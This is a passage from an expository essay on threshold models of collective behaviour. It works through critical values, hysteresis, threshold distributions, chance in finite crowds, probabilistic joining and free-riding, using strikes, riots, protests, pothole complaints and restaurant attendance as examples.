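As the mean threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.36, the final size of a strike that starts with nobody rises only from 0.7% to 8.3% of the workforce. Meanwhile, the low equilibrium and the tipping point move towards each other. At a mean of about 0.355, they merge at 12% participation and vanish. Just below that mean, the strike grows until it includes almost everyone.

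The exact critical value follows from two conditions. At the moment when two crossings merge, the curve only touches the diagonal, so it has the same height as the diagonal, F(x) = x, and the same slope, f(x) = 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (x − μ)/σ, which is the distance of x from the mean in standard deviations. The conditions become

Φ(z) = μ + σz and φ(z) = σ

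where φ is the standard bell curve itself. With σ = 0.20, the second condition gives z = −1.175 or z = +1.175. The negative value gives x = Φ(−1.175) = 0.120, and then μ = 0.120 + 0.20 × 1.175 = 0.355. The positive value gives x = 0.880 and μ = 0.645, where the high equilibrium merges with the tipping point.

Because those two critical values are far apart, a strike can persist after the conditions that started it are gone. If the hardship fund runs out after the strike has spread, and the mean threshold returns to 0.40, participation stays at 99.9%, which is still a stable equilibrium, rather than returning to 3.3%. Even at a mean of 0.60, where a new strike would attract almost nobody, the existing one would keep 96.7% of the workforce. It would collapse only if the mean rose above 0.645. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

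Granovetter and Soong found the same pattern in the market for a product that people are more willing to buy if others have bought it. A lower price reduces everyone's threshold. When a new product starts with no buyers, sales rise gradually as the price falls, until the curve touches the diagonal and any further cut sells the product to the whole market. In their example, no price would produce sales between the level where the curve touches the diagonal and the whole market. A firm could cut its price briefly, push sales past the tipping point and then restore the old price without losing the new customers. Granovetter and Soong warn that this is risky at the highest prices, where the tipping point is close to the high equilibrium and a small setback could send sales back towards zero.

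Participation becomes more sensitive to the mean threshold as the mean approaches its critical value, which gives some warning of the jump. With a mean of 0.40, lowering everyone's threshold by one percentage point makes another 0.37% of the group willing to join. Once they join, a further 0.14% become willing, and so on, for a total of about 0.6%. The total is f/(1 − f), where f is the slope of the curve at the equilibrium. With a mean of 0.36, the slope is 0.77 and the same reduction adds about 3.3%. At the critical value, the slope reaches 1 and the formula has no finite answer. These figures hold only for very small changes, but they show why equal reductions in the mean have such unequal effects.

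A tipping point is a level of participation, such as 28.8%, that a group can cross without any change in anyone's threshold. It differs from a critical value, which is a property of the thresholds, such as a mean of 0.355, and which a group can cross while participation is still low. Research on climate and ecosystems often calls both events tipping, but *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* describes a classification that separates them. In "bifurcation-induced" tipping, a slow change in conditions removes the equilibrium, while in "noise-induced" tipping, fluctuations carry the system away from an equilibrium that still exists. The review also notes that some definitions of a tipping point require a lasting change and others even allow a gradual one, so readers can't tell from the word alone which event a writer means.

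### Changing the spread

Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 and varied only the standard deviation. If nobody is rioting at the start, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2. The following figures, calculated from the same formula, show the jump and what happens after it.

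| Standard deviation | Participation reached from zero |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 4.0% |
| 12.3 | 100.0% |
| 30 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 65.9% |

The two tangency conditions reproduce the critical value. This time the mean is known and the standard deviation is not. Replacing σ with φ(z) in the first condition leaves one equation:

Φ(z) − zφ(z) = 0.25

Its only solution is z = −1.538. The critical standard deviation is φ(−1.538) = 0.122, and participation at that point is Φ(−1.538) = 0.062. In a crowd of 100, these values correspond to a standard deviation of 12.2 and about six rioters, as Granovetter reported.

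Participation eventually declines because a very wide spread gives many people thresholds too high for the others to meet. In the limit, half the group has thresholds below 0 and acts regardless, while the other half has thresholds above 100 and never acts, so participation approaches 50%.

Granovetter thought this mathematical explanation had "no substantive companion", meaning that nothing sociological could explain why such a small change in the spread of thresholds had such a large effect. That seems too pessimistic. A wider spread adds people with low thresholds and people with high ones, but in a riot that starts from zero, those with low thresholds matter first. They include more instigators and, more importantly, more people who will join soon after them. The slope of the curve is the number of people each additional rioter brings in, so each wave of recruits is smaller than the last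 where the slope is below 1 and larger where it is above 1. The riot dies out if it runs out of willing people before it reaches the part of the curve where the waves grow. At a standard deviation of 12.3, it just reaches that part.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) explain how thresholds can vary too little or too much for an action to spread. A group with too little variation lacks instigators and has a start-up problem, while a group with too much has a follow-up problem, because too many diehards resist influence and too few people will follow others. They also simulated groups of 100 across almost the full range of threshold means and standard deviations. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a thin band of combinations separated groups in which the action spread from groups in which it failed. In that band, the outcome depends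 heavily on who happens to turn up, so the action may or may not spread in a random sample of 100 people from a population at Granovetter's critical value.

If the spread is wide enough, the jump disappears. A curve can have a tipping point only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere, because it has to cross the diagonal from below. The slope of a normal curve is greatest at the mean, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.399/σ. Three crossings are therefore possible only if the standard deviation σ is below about 0.399. The mean must also lie within a certain range, which shrinks as the standard deviation grows.

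| Standard deviation | Means that give three crossings | Jump in participation when the mean falls below that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.214 to 0.786 | From 4.8% to 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.355 to 0.645 | From 12.0% to 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.452 to 0.548 | From 22.5% to 95.2% |
| 0.35 | 0.484 to 0.516 | From 30.4% to 85.7% |
| 0.40 or more | None | No jump |

With a standard deviation of 0.50, lowering the mean threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 raises participation from 50% to 67%. The increase is large, but participation passes through every level in between as the mean falls. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* describes a physical counterpart, a bundle of fibres that share a load. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breakages can destroy the whole bundle at once. If their strengths vary widely, damage may build up gradually, as the stronger fibres take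 over the load of the weaker ones.

The abrupt jump also occurs when people see only a few others, though at a different mean threshold. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) examines random networks in which each person has four neighbours and responds only to them. When thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the low equilibrium disappears abruptly as the mean falls to about 0.3. In a group whose members all watch each other, the critical mean is 0.214, as shown in the table above.

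### The other S-curve

Researchers who study the spread of new technologies also draw S-curves, but with time on the horizontal axis. The sociologist Everett Rogers described adoption times as bell-shaped, with a few early innovators, a large middle group and some laggards, so the total number of adopters rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The participation curve has no time axis, and it includes levels of participation that the group never reaches.

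Cumulative adoption does not always follow Rogers' S-curve when thresholds are normally distributed, although *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* states that it does. In the group with a mean threshold of 0.40, adoption that starts from nobody stops at 3.3%. With a mean of 0.35, it reaches nearly everyone, but along a different path from Rogers' curve.

| Round | Participation with a mean of 0.35 |
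|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 11.9% |
| 15 | 14.9% |
| 20 | 22.4% |
| 22 | 33.5% |
| 23 | 47.1% |
| 24 | 72.7% |
| 25 | 97.0% |
| 26 | 99.9% |

Growth is quick at first, slows almost to a halt around 12%, and then speeds up sharply. It takes nine rounds, from the 6th to the 15th, to go from about 10% to 15%, but only five to go from 22% to 97%. The slow stretch occurs where the low equilibrium used to be. The curve no longer touches the diagonal there, but the gap is only half a percentage point, so only half a percent of the group joins in each round. With a mean of 0.354, closer to the critical value, the gap is a tenth of a point and the whole process takes more than 50 rounds. An observer who saw participation stuck near 12% for several rounds would probably think it had settled, although there is no equilibrium there.

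An S-curve over time doesn't imply an S-shaped participation curve either. Suppose the density of thresholds is highest at 0 and falls steadily to zero at 1, so that f(x) = 2(1 − x) and F(x) = 2x − x². This participation curve bends only one way and lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1. If 1% of the group starts, participation goes to 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72%, 92% and 99%. Plotted over time, these figures form an S, even though any start at all is enough to bring in the whole group.

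Models without thresholds can produce the same pattern. In the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales, adoption spreads like an infection, and each contact with an adopter has the same chance of producing another. A chart of total adoption is therefore weak evidence of a tipping point, though the details of its shape may be more informative. According to Watts and Dodds, H. Peyton Young reanalysed data on the spread of hybrid corn in the United States and suggested in 2006 that a threshold model explained the data better than a Bass-style model.

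### Other distributions

Granovetter assumed a normal distribution because he considered it typical of populations in which no strong tendency distorts preferences away from regular variation around a central value. He had no evidence that riot thresholds followed one, and said there was little point in working through many distributions without some reason to expect a particular one. He wanted to show that sudden jumps don't depend on evenly spaced thresholds like those of the crowd in the square, a pattern Macy and Evtushenko call empirically implausible. The normal case is enough to show this, but not to predict what a real group will do, even if one knows the average and spread of its thresholds.

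Two large groups can have the same mean threshold, 0.27, and the same standard deviation, 0.144, but very different turnouts. If thresholds are normally distributed with that spread, the low equilibrium disappears when the mean falls below 0.283, so nearly everyone joins. If thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.52, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody joins. The first group includes a few instigators because the normal distribution has a tail below 0. The outcome depends on this small part of the distribution, which an observer would know least about.

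Evenly spread thresholds can produce either one crossing or three. If they cover a range of width w, the slope of the curve within that range is 1/w. In an example from *Threshold Models*, thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.6, so the slope is 2. The participation curve is flat, then steep, then flat, like an S with corners. It crosses the diagonal at stable equilibria of 0% and 100% and at a tipping point of 20%.

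In another example from the same chapter, thresholds run from −0.4 to 1.2. The slope is then only 0.625, and the curve crosses the diagonal once, at 66.7% participation. A quarter of this group always takes part and an eighth never does. If the eighth who never take part leave, participation among the rest rises at once to 76% because the group is smaller. This sets off a cascade until everyone who stayed takes part, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

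Threshold distributions with two peaks matter for politics because a polarised society may contain many people who are nearly ready to protest, many who are very reluctant and few in between. *Equilibria of Collective Action in Different Distributions of Protest Thresholds* (Yin, 1998) compares how normal, two-peaked and skewed distributions affect an opposition movement. If half the population has thresholds clustered around 0.20 and the other half around 0.70, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the participation curve has two steep sections and crosses the diagonal five times.

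| Crossing | Type |
|---|---|
| 0% | Stable |
| 18.3% | Tipping point |
| 50% | Stable |
| 68.3% | Tipping point |
| 100% | Stable |

A protest that starts with 20% of this population grows to half of it and stops. It would have to pass a second tipping point, at 68.3%, to win over the rest. A single normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would also give a tipping point, but no stable level near 50%. Granovetter and Soong argue more generally, for consumer demand, that a distribution with several peaks and valleys produces more jumps and more separate regions of sales.

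Fontanari replaces the normal distribution with the beta distribution, which keeps all thresholds between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that control its shape. In finite groups with a single instigator, he finds the same sensitivity to small changes. The sensitivity therefore doesn't come from the bell curve's tails, although the critical value of 12.2 is specific to the normal distribution.

Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, object to the normal distribution on different grounds. With a moderate spread, it usually predicts that either almost nobody or almost everybody will act, whereas in reality some people never join a movement however large it becomes. The examples above bear this out for standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20, though less so for wider ones. Wiedermann and colleagues divide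 the population into people who certainly act, people who never act and people whose choice depends on others. If a is the share who certainly act and c the share whose choice depends on others, the rule becomes

r(t + 1) = a + c × F(r(t))

where F now describes the thresholds of the people whose choice depends on others. Suppose that 10% of a population always act, 30% never do, and the remaining 60% have the same normal thresholds as before, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The stable equilibria are now 18.4% and 61.6% instead of 3.3% and 99.9%, and the tipping point moves from 28.8% to 40%. The committed minority raises participation at the low equilibrium more than fivefold, but the people who never act make it harder for a movement to tip.

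## How much of the outcome is chance?

A person could know the threshold of everyone in a city and still not know who will be in the square on a given evening. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, another 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. If a crowd of 100 had exactly one person at each threshold, everyone would riot, but a random crowd of 100 almost never has exactly one of each.

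Each person in a random crowd of 100 has a 99% chance of not being an instigator, so the chance that the crowd contains no instigator and nobody riots is 0.99^100, or 0.37. The chance that the crowd has a single instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so that the riot stops at one person, is 0.14. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although they come from the same city as the crowds that riot in large numbers. Granovetter admitted that it may "stretch the imagination a bit" to treat crowds as simple random samples, but he cited evidence that casual groups form more or less at random. The assumption is less convincing for a protest that people have heard about in advance, because instigators are probably more likely than others to turn up.

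### The riots of the 1960s

Granovetter used this argument to reinterpret a finding about American cities. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had looked for characteristics of cities that might explain the number and severity of their racial disorders between 1961 and 1968. Only two had an important effect. The absolute size of the Black population mattered most, and whether the city was in the South mattered much less. Spilerman thought that the causes of the riots were national, and that a city with more Black residents had more people who might join a disorder and more incidents that might start one.

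Granovetter pointed out that the number of incidents could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose each incident attracts a crowd from the same distribution of thresholds, and each crowd has a 10% chance of growing large enough to be reported as a riot. A town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a riot, but a city with ten has only a 35% chance (0.9^10). The city appears much more prone to riots even though its residents are no more willing to join one.

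The figure of 10% is an illustration, and the argument shows only that chance could explain the correlation. Counting incidents as well as riots would be a better test. If Granovetter is right, roughly the same share of incidents should turn into riots in every city. If a larger pool of willing people makes each incident more likely to become a riot, the share should be higher in cities with larger Black populations.

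Granovetter suggested that threshold models might also explain why the same family planning programme often has different results in areas with nearly identical average preferences.

### The chance that everyone joins

Suppose a crowd has n people, and each person's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. Everyone joins if at least one person has a threshold of 0, at least two have thresholds of 1 or lower, at least three have thresholds of 2 or lower, and so on. The probability of this is

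(n + 1)^(n − 1) / n^n

Suppose each person in a crowd of n has a threshold drawn independently, with every whole number from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. For two people, the chance that everyone joins is 3/4, because the action fails only if each waits for the other. The chance is 2.7% for 100 people and 0.27% for 1,000. In large crowds it is close to e/n, where e is about 2.718.

The formula comes from a puzzle about parking. In the puzzle, n cars drive one at a time into a one-way street with n spaces, and each driver has a favourite space. Drivers take their favourite if it is free and otherwise the next free space further along. All n cars find a space only if at least one driver prefers the first space, at least two prefer one of the first two, and so on. The conditions for a full riot are the same, with a threshold of 0 corresponding to a preference for the first space. In mathematics,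 a parking function is a list of preferences that lets every car park.

We can count these lists by adding one extra space and bending the street into a circle, so that drivers can keep circling until they find a space. There are now (n + 1)^n possible lists of preferences. Every car parks and one space stays empty. By symmetry, each of the n + 1 spaces is equally likely to be the empty one. The cars all fit in the original street exactly when the extra space is empty, which is true of one list in every n + 1, or (n + 1)^(n − 1) lists. Dividing by the n^n lists possible in the original street gives the probability.

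A similar count gives the chance that the riot stops at exactly k people. Those k people must be able to complete a riot among themselves, and the other n − k must all have thresholds above k. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, the probability is

C(n, k) × (k + 1)^(k − 1) × (n − k − 1)^(n − k) / n^n

For a crowd of 100, this formula gives the following results.

| Final number of rioters | Share of random crowds |
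|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 to 10 | 26.7% |
| 11 to 50 | 14.1% |
| 51 to 99 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 2.7% |

The average is about 12 rioters, but few crowds end up near it. Most riots stop almost at once, and a few large ones raise the average.

### Exact results from 2026

Fontanari gives a lower chance of a full cascade, exactly 1/N in a population of N, or 1% for 100 people. The two results are consistent because they describe different crowds. Fontanari's crowd always contains exactly one instigator, and the other 99 thresholds range from 1 to 100 instead of from 0 to 99, so anyone with a threshold of 100 never joins. The same parking count, with 99 cars and 100 possible preferences, gives 1/100. The average number of rioters is the same in both versions and grows roughly with the square root of the crowd's size, so it is about 125 in a crowd of 10,000, or 1.25%.

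A full cascade can be far less likely with other distributions of thresholds. Suppose high thresholds are more common than low ones, so that F(x) = x². *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, a later paper by Fontanari, gives formulas that imply each person added to a large crowd then lowers the chance of a full cascade by about 26%. A cascade needs enough people with sufficiently low thresholds, and those thresholds must also be spread out so that somebody is ready to join at every stage, which can be very unlikely in itself. The earlier paper's approximation missed this effect because it assumed that, in a large population, having enough people with low thresholds would keep a cascade from stalling. In the rare crowds from this population that do produce a large cascade, the recruits' thresholds are close to evenly spread, like those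 of the original crowd in the square.

The later paper also corrects an estimate for a population with many stubborn people, where each new participant brings in half a person on average. A lone instigator should then lead to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 participants in total, whatever the population size. Simulations in the earlier paper had suggested 1.2. Fontanari credits the correct figure to a comment by another researcher, Zeraoulia.

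A movement may also begin with an organised group instead of one person. Fontanari and Bianca Ishikawa solved the model for a starting group of any size. If the other people's thresholds are evenly spread, the chance that everyone joins equals the starting group's share of the population, so ten committed people in a crowd of 100 have a 10% chance of bringing in everyone else.

When the participation curve is S-shaped, chance can instead decide whether the action stalls or spreads to everyone. Ishikawa and Fontanari use the curve F(x) = 3x² − 2x³ for everyone outside the starting group. In an infinitely large population, participation stalls at 25% or less if the starting group is no more than one-ninth of the population, and reaches 100% if the group is any larger. In a large but finite population with a starting group of exactly one-ninth, about half of cascades stall near 25% and the rest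 reach everyone. Average participation is 62.5%, but almost no cascade stops near that level.

The range of starting group sizes that leave the outcome uncertain, measured as a share of the population, narrows in proportion to the square root of the population. In a population of 10,000, the limiting formula gives a starting group of 10.6% about a 10% chance of success and one of 11.6% about a 90% chance. Real success rates would be somewhat lower, because they approach the formula's values very slowly as the population grows. For a starting group of the critical size, where the formula gives 50%, the population must be a million times larger to reduce the shortfall to a tenth.

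Chance matters much less when a group is far from a critical value. In the previous section's example, thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the low equilibrium is 3.3%. Ishikawa and Fontanari's formula for ordinary stable equilibria implies that participation in random samples of 10,000 people would vary around that figure with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points.

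### People who do not switch at an exact number

In all of these calculations, chance affects only who is in the crowd, and the crowd's thresholds then determine everything that follows. Macy and Evtushenko object that real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. They note that Granovetter and Soong defended exact thresholds in 1983 as a simplification, because models with random behaviour were hard to solve.

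Macy and Evtushenko replace the exact switch with a probability. If a person's threshold is T and the share of the group taking part in the previous round was L, both in percentage points, the probability that the person takes part in the next round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

The number m controls how closely people follow their thresholds. When m is very large, the rule is the same as Granovetter's. Most of the simulations use m = 0.2, which gives these probabilities.

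| Participation compared with the person's threshold | Chance of taking part |
|---|---|
| 20 points below | 1.8% |
| 10 points below | 11.9% |
| 5 points below | 26.9% |
| Equal | 50.0% |
| 10 points above | 88.1% |
| 20 points above | 98.2% |

Everyone decides again in each round, so people can leave as well as join. If no one could leave, everyone would eventually join by accident.

One study drew 100 random samples of 100 people from a population whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which Granovetter had found to be the critical value. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. Adding randomness to people's behaviour made the outcome more predictable, as practically every cascade then reached the whole group within about 25 rounds.

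They repeated the simulations with groups of 10 and 1,000, keeping the mean and standard deviation at the same percentages of the group. In the table, variation means the standard deviation of final participation across samples.

| Group size | Average participation, exact thresholds | Variation, exact thresholds | Result with m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 27 points | Variation still 21 points after 100 rounds |
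| 100 | 25% | 42 points | Nearly everyone joins within about 25 rounds |
| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | Everyone joins within about 10 rounds |

Treating thresholds as percentages matters here. If people needed to see 25 others take part regardless of group size, a crowd of 1,000 would be easy to set off, and its success would be unsurprising.

Random behaviour has a weaker effect when thresholds are evenly spread. Macy and Evtushenko took evenly spaced thresholds and created a gap at a random position in each group. When people followed their thresholds exactly, final participation averaged about half and varied by 31 points. Random behaviour made the outcomes cluster somewhat more closely around a similar average but didn't produce full participation. The participation curve in these groups is so close to the diagonal that little pushes participation upwards once it has passed the gap.

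### Where the extra instigators come from

In the population with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about 2% of people are instigators if thresholds are exact. With m = 0.2, about 5% are expected to act when nobody else is, because many people with low but positive thresholds have a small chance of starting on their own. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation. The same randomness also helps a cascade cross gaps between thresholds later on, since someone with a threshold of 12 may well join when only ten people are acting.

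Group size matters for the same reason. If each randomly chosen person has a 5% chance of acting at the start, nobody acts in the first round in 60% of groups of 10 but in fewer than 1% of groups of 100. The gaps between thresholds are also wider in small groups, and there are fewer people who might happen to bridge those gaps.

Macy and Evtushenko checked whether the result depended on their gradual probability rule. They kept a sharp switch at each threshold but gave everyone a 3% chance of doing the opposite of what their threshold implied. The cascades still succeeded, so occasional deviations are enough to produce the result.

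But the rule also changes the group's average behaviour, and this accounts for much of the result. On average, adding random behaviour to thresholds has the same effect as spreading the thresholds more widely. For m = 0.2, the random part has a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. Combining it with the thresholds' original 12.2 gives √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15.2. At that spread, a group with a mean of 25 has no low equilibrium, and the participation curve is about four percentage points above the diagonal even where the two are closest. The simulations therefore compare a group at its critical value with a group well past it.

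Repeated chances to join probably explain the rest. A crowd of 100 with exact thresholds and a spread of 15.2 could still stop permanently at a gap between thresholds. When people decide afresh each round, a cascade that stalls in one round may resume in the next.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The choice of m = 0.2 is less modest than the average deviation rate of only 3% suggests, because the deviations are concentrated among people close to their thresholds, who decide whether a cascade continues. The next table gives the approximate spread of exact thresholds that would produce the same average behaviour as each value of m, starting from the original 12.2.

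| m | Chance of joining when participation is 10 points too low | Equivalent spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 21.9 |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 12.7 |
| 1 | Less than 0.01% | 12.3 |

With m = 1, which Macy and Evtushenko describe as nearly deterministic, the curve is less than 0.2 percentage points above the diagonal where the gap is narrowest. In a crowd of 100, that is a fraction of one person, so the outcome again depends mostly on who turns up. Macy and Evtushenko don't report any measurements of how closely people follow their thresholds, so we can't tell from the simulations which row is realistic.

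Random behaviour moves the unpredictable region but does not remove it. For a mean threshold of 25 and m = 0.2, the critical spread falls from 12.2 to about 8. Groups with a spread of 10 should now reach full participation, whereas almost nobody in them would act if thresholds were exact. Groups with a spread slightly below 8 still have a low equilibrium, which they escape only if enough people happen to act early at the same time. Macy and Evtushenko found a second unpredictable region of this kind when they simulated a wide range of means and spreads. Random behaviour made some of their simulated cascades succeed that would otherwise have failed, but never made one fail that would otherwise have succeeded. They suggest that unexpected failures are more likely to result from who is in the group, while unexpected successes, possibly including surprise revolutions, are more likely to result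 from someone acting out of character.

In this second region, the outcome depends heavily on how much time the group has. A group with a 1% chance of escaping its low equilibrium in each round has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 rounds and a 99% chance within 500. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of large groups to build enthusiasm and be patient, and leaders of small groups to make sure the instigators show up. Patience makes more sense when people look around and reconsider every minute than when they meet once a month or when the police are likely to clear the square after an hour.

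The simulations also assume that people deviate from their thresholds independently, so in a large group one person's boldness offsets another's caution. But a rumour that the police are coming affects everyone at once, so its effect doesn't average out. Suppose the rumour raises every threshold by five points, which moves the mean from 25 to 30. Even with m = 0.2, the participation curve then meets the diagonal at about 5%, and a crowd of 1,000 would probably stall there. Without the rumour, all of them would have joined within about ten rounds.

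## Does a larger turnout make people more willing to join, or less?

The threshold rule assumes that people become more willing to act as more others do. Economists call such acts strategic complements. If a larger turnout instead makes people less willing to join, the acts are strategic substitutes.

There are good reasons to expect complementarity, meaning that a larger turnout makes people more willing to join. If the police can arrest only 50 people, each protester's risk of arrest is 50% in a crowd of 100 but 1% in a crowd of 5,000. A larger protest may also be more likely to succeed, and people may want to be able to say they took part in a success. Friends and neighbours may think better of a protest that many people attend. Most recent models of protest include at least one of these effects. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2016 review article's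 statement that complementarity "characterizes mass protests".

The argument for substitutes is associated with the economist Mancur Olson and his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. If a protest gets a bad law repealed, people who stayed home benefit as much as people who marched. Someone who expects enough others to march can therefore free ride, enjoying the result without giving up an afternoon or risking arrest.

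This argument differs from Olson's more general point that one person's contribution to a large group's cause often makes too little difference to be worth making. Someone who stays home for that reason would do so whatever the turnout. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, point out that people can sensibly leave the work to others only if they would otherwise have found it worth doing themselves.

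### Potholes and lawyers

Oliver and her co-authors argued that the effect of other people's contributions on a person's willingness to join depends on the production function, which relates the total contributed to the chance of getting what the group wants. The function is accelerating if each contribution raises that chance by more than the one before, and decelerating if each raises it by less.

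One of their examples is telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, and further calls raise it to 70%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. In a poor district with little political influence, the first 20 calls give only a 1% chance, and the next 20 raise it to 10%. Another 20 worry city hall enough to raise it to 90%.

Suppose that in both districts a repair is worth $30 to each resident and making a call is $1 worth of trouble. For the poor district, the table gives averages over each batch of 20 calls.

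| District | Calls already made | Added chance of repair from one more call | Value to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 0 | 40 points | $12.00 |
| Middle-class | 1 | 30 points | $9.00 |
| Middle-class | 2 | 10 points | $3.00 |
| Middle-class | 3 | 5 points | $1.50 |
| Middle-class | 4 | 3 points | $0.90 |
| Poor | 0 to 19 | 0.05 points | $0.015 |
| Poor | 20 to 39 | 0.45 points | $0.135 |
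| Poor | 40 to 59 | 4 points | $1.20 |

The residents of both districts care equally about potholes. In the middle-class district, four people call, and after that nobody else is willing to. In the poor district, residents have a threshold of 40, so nobody calls, although another 20 people would if 40 already had.

If every call added the same amount, nobody's decision would depend on anyone else's. At 2 points per call, a call would be worth 60 cents and nobody would make one. At 4 points, everyone would call until the repair was certain.

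The same authors also imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is due to close, which would cost the owners $20,000 each on average. A legal fund of $100,000 would certainly save the school. Suppose the school board wants to keep the neighbourhood's support, so that spending $10,000 on a lawyer's first letters gives a 90% chance of saving the school, and another $10,000 raises it to only 92%. An owner with $20,000 at stake who pays $2,000 towards the first $10,000 raises the chance by 18 points, which is worth $3,600 to that owner. Once five owners have each paid this, a further $2,000 adds 0.4 points, worth $80.

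This is where free riding in the everyday sense occurs. With the spread of stakes that Oliver and colleagues assume, 630 owners would be willing to pay towards the first $10,000, but only five need to. Each of the 630 would pay if nobody else were going to, but would prefer somebody else to do it, so in theory they could all wait for each other. Oliver and colleagues expect that the owners with the most to lose will usually pay, partly because everyone else assumes they will.

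If the neighbourhood has no political influence, the production function may accelerate instead. In one version, an owner named Jones has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to spend. His $10,000 raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, worth $468 to him, so he loses $9,532 if he contributes alone. Contributing alone would be worthwhile only if he had more than $640,000 at stake. But if his contribution led others to put in the remaining $90,000, the school would be safe and he would come out $20,000 ahead. He could also propose an agreement that returns everyone's money unless the full $100,000 comes in. Signing would then be worthwhile for anyone in his position with more than $10,000 at stake. Like Schelling's coalition of helmet wearers, the agreement lets people compare joining together with not joining at all.

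The production function also affects who should go first. In a riot with ordinary thresholds, the keenest people start and their example brings in the more reluctant. With a decelerating function, the keenest people make the most productive contributions, and the others don't find the remaining ones worth making. Total contributions are highest if the least interested people give first, which they are unlikely to volunteer to do. In simulations where the group had roughly the resources it needed, letting the most interested go first reduced the total by as much as 20% to 30%. A rich donor can avoid this problem by promising to match small gifts, which makes the small donors go first.

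Many real causes have both kinds of production function at different stages. The first contributions achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little again. In the poor district, at most a 10% chance of improvement remains after 60 calls, so residents soon lose interest again. They are willing to call when about 40 to 60 others have, but not when fewer or many more have.

### People who join and then leave

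Granovetter considered people like this in his 1978 paper. In an unfamiliar town, an almost empty restaurant looks like a bad sign, so most people want to see some other diners before they sit down, but they will go elsewhere if it is so full that the wait would be long. Similarly, a cautious rioter might join when half the crowd is rioting but leave when 90% are, for fear that such a large riot will bring reprisals.

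These people have a lower threshold, at which they join, and an upper threshold, at which they leave. Let F(x) be the share of people whose lower threshold is x or below, and G(x) the share whose upper threshold is x or below. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, so the share willing to take part is F(x) − G(x). Granovetter's rule becomes

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)) − G(r(t))

The participation curve can now fall as well as rise. Suppose 100 people in a small town decide each Saturday whether to eat at its only restaurant, based on how full it was the Saturday before. Ten of them will go even if it was empty. The lower thresholds of the other 90 run evenly from 0% to 45%, and the upper thresholds of all 100 run evenly from 50% to 100%. As the previous Saturday's turnout increases, the curve rises from 10% to 100%, stays there between 45% and 50%, and then falls to zero.

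| Saturday | Diners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 6 | 40 |
| 7 | 90 |
| 8 | 20 |
| 9 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 11 | 0 |

The restaurant then repeats the same 11-week cycle. An observer would have trouble finding any pattern in these numbers, but nobody's tastes have changed and nothing is random.

The equilibrium is at 66.7%, but the curve's slope there is −2, so one diner too many leads to two too few, then four too many. When the participation curve can slope downward, a stable equilibrium needs a slope above −1 as well as below 1.

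The oscillation also depends on everyone reacting at once to old information. If a random half of the town reconsiders each week and the rest do what they did last time, attendance rises from 0 to 5%, 13%, 24%, 41% and 66%, and then settles at about 67%.

Schelling discussed a case in which each choice becomes less attractive as more people make it, such as driving or staying at home when the roads may be congested. He concluded that the numbers would settle where the two choices were equally good, provided that people's adjustment was damped. Bischi and Merlone showed what can happen when it isn't. In one of their examples, driving and staying at home are equally good when 25% of people stay at home. Driving is better if more stay at home and worse if fewer do.

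Suppose that each day, half the people who made the worse choice switch to the other one, which is a limiting case of their model. If 20% stay at home today, driving was the worse choice, so half of the 80% who drove stay at home tomorrow. With 60% at home, the roads are clear enough that driving is the better choice, so half of those 60% drive the next day. The share at home ends up cycling through 14%, 57% and 29%. It never settles at 25%, even though everybody has the same payoffs and is trying to choose well. Slower reactions would bring it to 25%, as Schelling expected.

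Such cycles are more plausible for weekly demonstrations than for a single afternoon in a square, because people in the square can see the crowd change and respond a few at a time.

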